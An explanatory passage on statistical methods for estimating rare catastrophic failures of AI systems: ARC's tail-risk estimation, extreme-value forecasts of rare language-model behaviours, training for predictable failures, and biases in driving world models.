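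The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a research programme that aims to estimate the probability of a rare failure without finding an example of one. The method models the distribution of a network's internal activity and follows it layer by layer to the output. Suppose a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active together, and each is active on one input in 100. The probability of catastrophe is 10⁻⁴⁰ if the features are independent, but one in 100 if they always occur together. The method therefore has to represent dependence between features accurately.

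The researchers reported that they had not yet outperformed importance sampling. The main difficulty with KL divergence also affects one of their methods, which chooses its description of each layer by minimising KL. They warn that this may ignore a feature such as "lethality", which could be very informative about catastrophes but nearly useless for typical inputs. They want a loss that is more sensitive to catastrophes, but how to define it is still an open question. The programme also needs a reliable automatic detector of catastrophic outputs, which they did not know how to build.

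### Forecasts from small tests

Another approach extrapolates from requests that developers have tested to the much larger number that users will send. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the failure probability r of each test request and convert it into a score:

ψ = −log(−log r)

The method takes the ten highest scores and fits a straight line to the logarithm of the share of requests that score above ψ. Extending the line gives the score that one request in n should exceed. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, motivates the straight line.

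For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a one-in-a-million probability of failure and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000. Then −log r falls from 13.8 to 9.2, which is two thirds of its earlier value. The line implies that it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in requests, so the riskiest of 10,000 should fail about 0.2 per cent of the time and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1.7 per cent.

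Jones and colleagues tested forecasts made from samples of 100 to 1,000 requests against sets of 10,000 to 90,000. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a specific harmful output were within a factor of ten of the truth 72 per cent of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were off by much more than a factor of ten. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a lognormal distribution. Jones and colleagues assumed that future requests come from the same distribution as the test requests, which may not hold if users adapt to the model.

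Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, explain when such forecasts go wrong. At nearly all practical settings, fitting a line to the ten highest scores tends to overpredict the risk, which is the safer error. However, the forecast can be far too low if the test set misses a rare group of requests with high failure rates. In one of their simulations, an agent crosses a grid while avoiding traps, and 0.15 per cent of layouts are full of traps. A deployment contains about three of these layouts, but about 86 per cent of test sets contain none, so a line fitted to scores from those test sets cannot account for them.

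The fitted line estimates the score that one request in n exceeds. Even if the fit is perfect, the highest score among n requests is above that level about 63 per cent of the time, so the estimate is not an upper limit.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself to make its failures easier to forecast. They penalise forecast errors but block changes that would make a task riskier. In the grid, the squared forecast error for the worst case fell 14-fold, and the worst-case loss fell by more than two-thirds. However, the training data included the dangerous layouts, so the experiment shows how to handle a kind of failure developers already know about.

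### Errors in the model and failures nobody named

Importance sampling inside a world model estimates q, the probability of a crash in the model, rather than p, the probability on the road. If q is one in a million and p is one in 10,000, then 540 well-chosen simulations put the crash rate at about one in a million. More simulations make that estimate more precise but don't correct the hundredfold error. If the model gives crashes zero probability, every crash that G produces has a weight of zero, so the estimate is also zero.

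This is a realistic concern because many driving models learn only from trips without collisions. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) points out that the dangerous situations in such a model's training data all ended safely, so a dangerous plan may look as safe as a cautious one. Seo and colleagues found the same problem when they tried to steer a model trained without collisions towards a crash. It produced fewer convincing collisions than a version trained on collisions did without steering.

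A model trained on crashes can still give them the wrong probability. *CaliBench* (2026) found that leading video models concentrate too much probability on a few outcomes, and often on a single one, even when each video looks realistic. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tested seven world models and found that a model can match a robot's success rate in a reference environment but still misrepresent how the robot fails or under what conditions. A model that passes a check on its overall success rate could therefore still give a badly wrong estimate for a specific failure.

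The estimates also cover only the failures that someone thought to define. A developer can add up the probabilities of speeding, skidding and wrong-way trucks, but the total leaves out any cause missing from the list. Using real trips to show that the crash rate is below five in a million is expensive, because it takes 600,000 trips without a crash. But that limit covers crashes from any cause, listed or not, provided that road conditions and the car's software stay the same.
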